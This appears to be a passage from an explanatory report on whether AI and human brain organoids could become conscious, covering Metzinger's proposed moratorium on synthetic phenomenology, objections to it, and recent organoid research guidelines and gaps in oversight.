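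In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on *synthetic phenomenology*, or artificial conscious experience. He starts from the principle that all sentient beings, and only they, matter morally in their own right, and he fears that conscious machines could lead to an explosion of suffering. Software is easy to copy, so a company that made one suffering system could run millions. Metzinger suggests that further research could lead to an earlier repeal, a longer ban or more precise rules.

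*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument rests on a category error and is unsound as it stands. Another possible reply is that engineers could reproduce what pain does, such as making a robot avoid damage, without any suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether this is possible.

There is no accepted way to tell which AI research might produce consciousness, so a narrow ban might miss the dangerous work and a broad one could stop much of the field, including medical uses. Research on how to recognise sentience in AI would cost far less than a broad ban, and it could supply the evidence needed to decide whether any ban is justified.

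### Current guidelines for organoid research

China issued national guidelines in 2025, which *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026) calls the first of their kind. They require laboratories to check for consciousness with more than one type of measurement, and they cap the proportion of human cells in *chimeras* (here, animals carrying human cells). A cap is easy to state and enforce, but the location and function of the human cells may matter more than their proportion.

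The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) also updated its guidelines in 2025, but the changes concerned models of human embryos grown from stem cells. *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies* (2025) recommends designing experiments around explicit scientific questions and sharing methods and data. These practices should make the research more reliable, but they don't include criteria for when a laboratory should stop.

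In 2024, the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely and 16 colleagues met to draft ethical recommendations for human neural organoid research. They ended up wondering whether they had the knowledge or legitimacy to do so, according to The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. They invited a wider group to the next meeting, in November 2025 at Asilomar, where biologists had set limits on recombinant DNA research fifty years earlier.

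The summary of the meeting's report, from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute (2026), describes several gaps in oversight. University review boards consider one experiment at a time. Professional societies update their guidelines too slowly, and national academies write reports only when somebody funds them. Another concern in the summary is that clinics might sell unproven organoid treatments to desperate patients. No international body monitors the field, so if a laboratory grew an organoid with sleep-wake cycles, nobody outside its country would be responsible for noticing.
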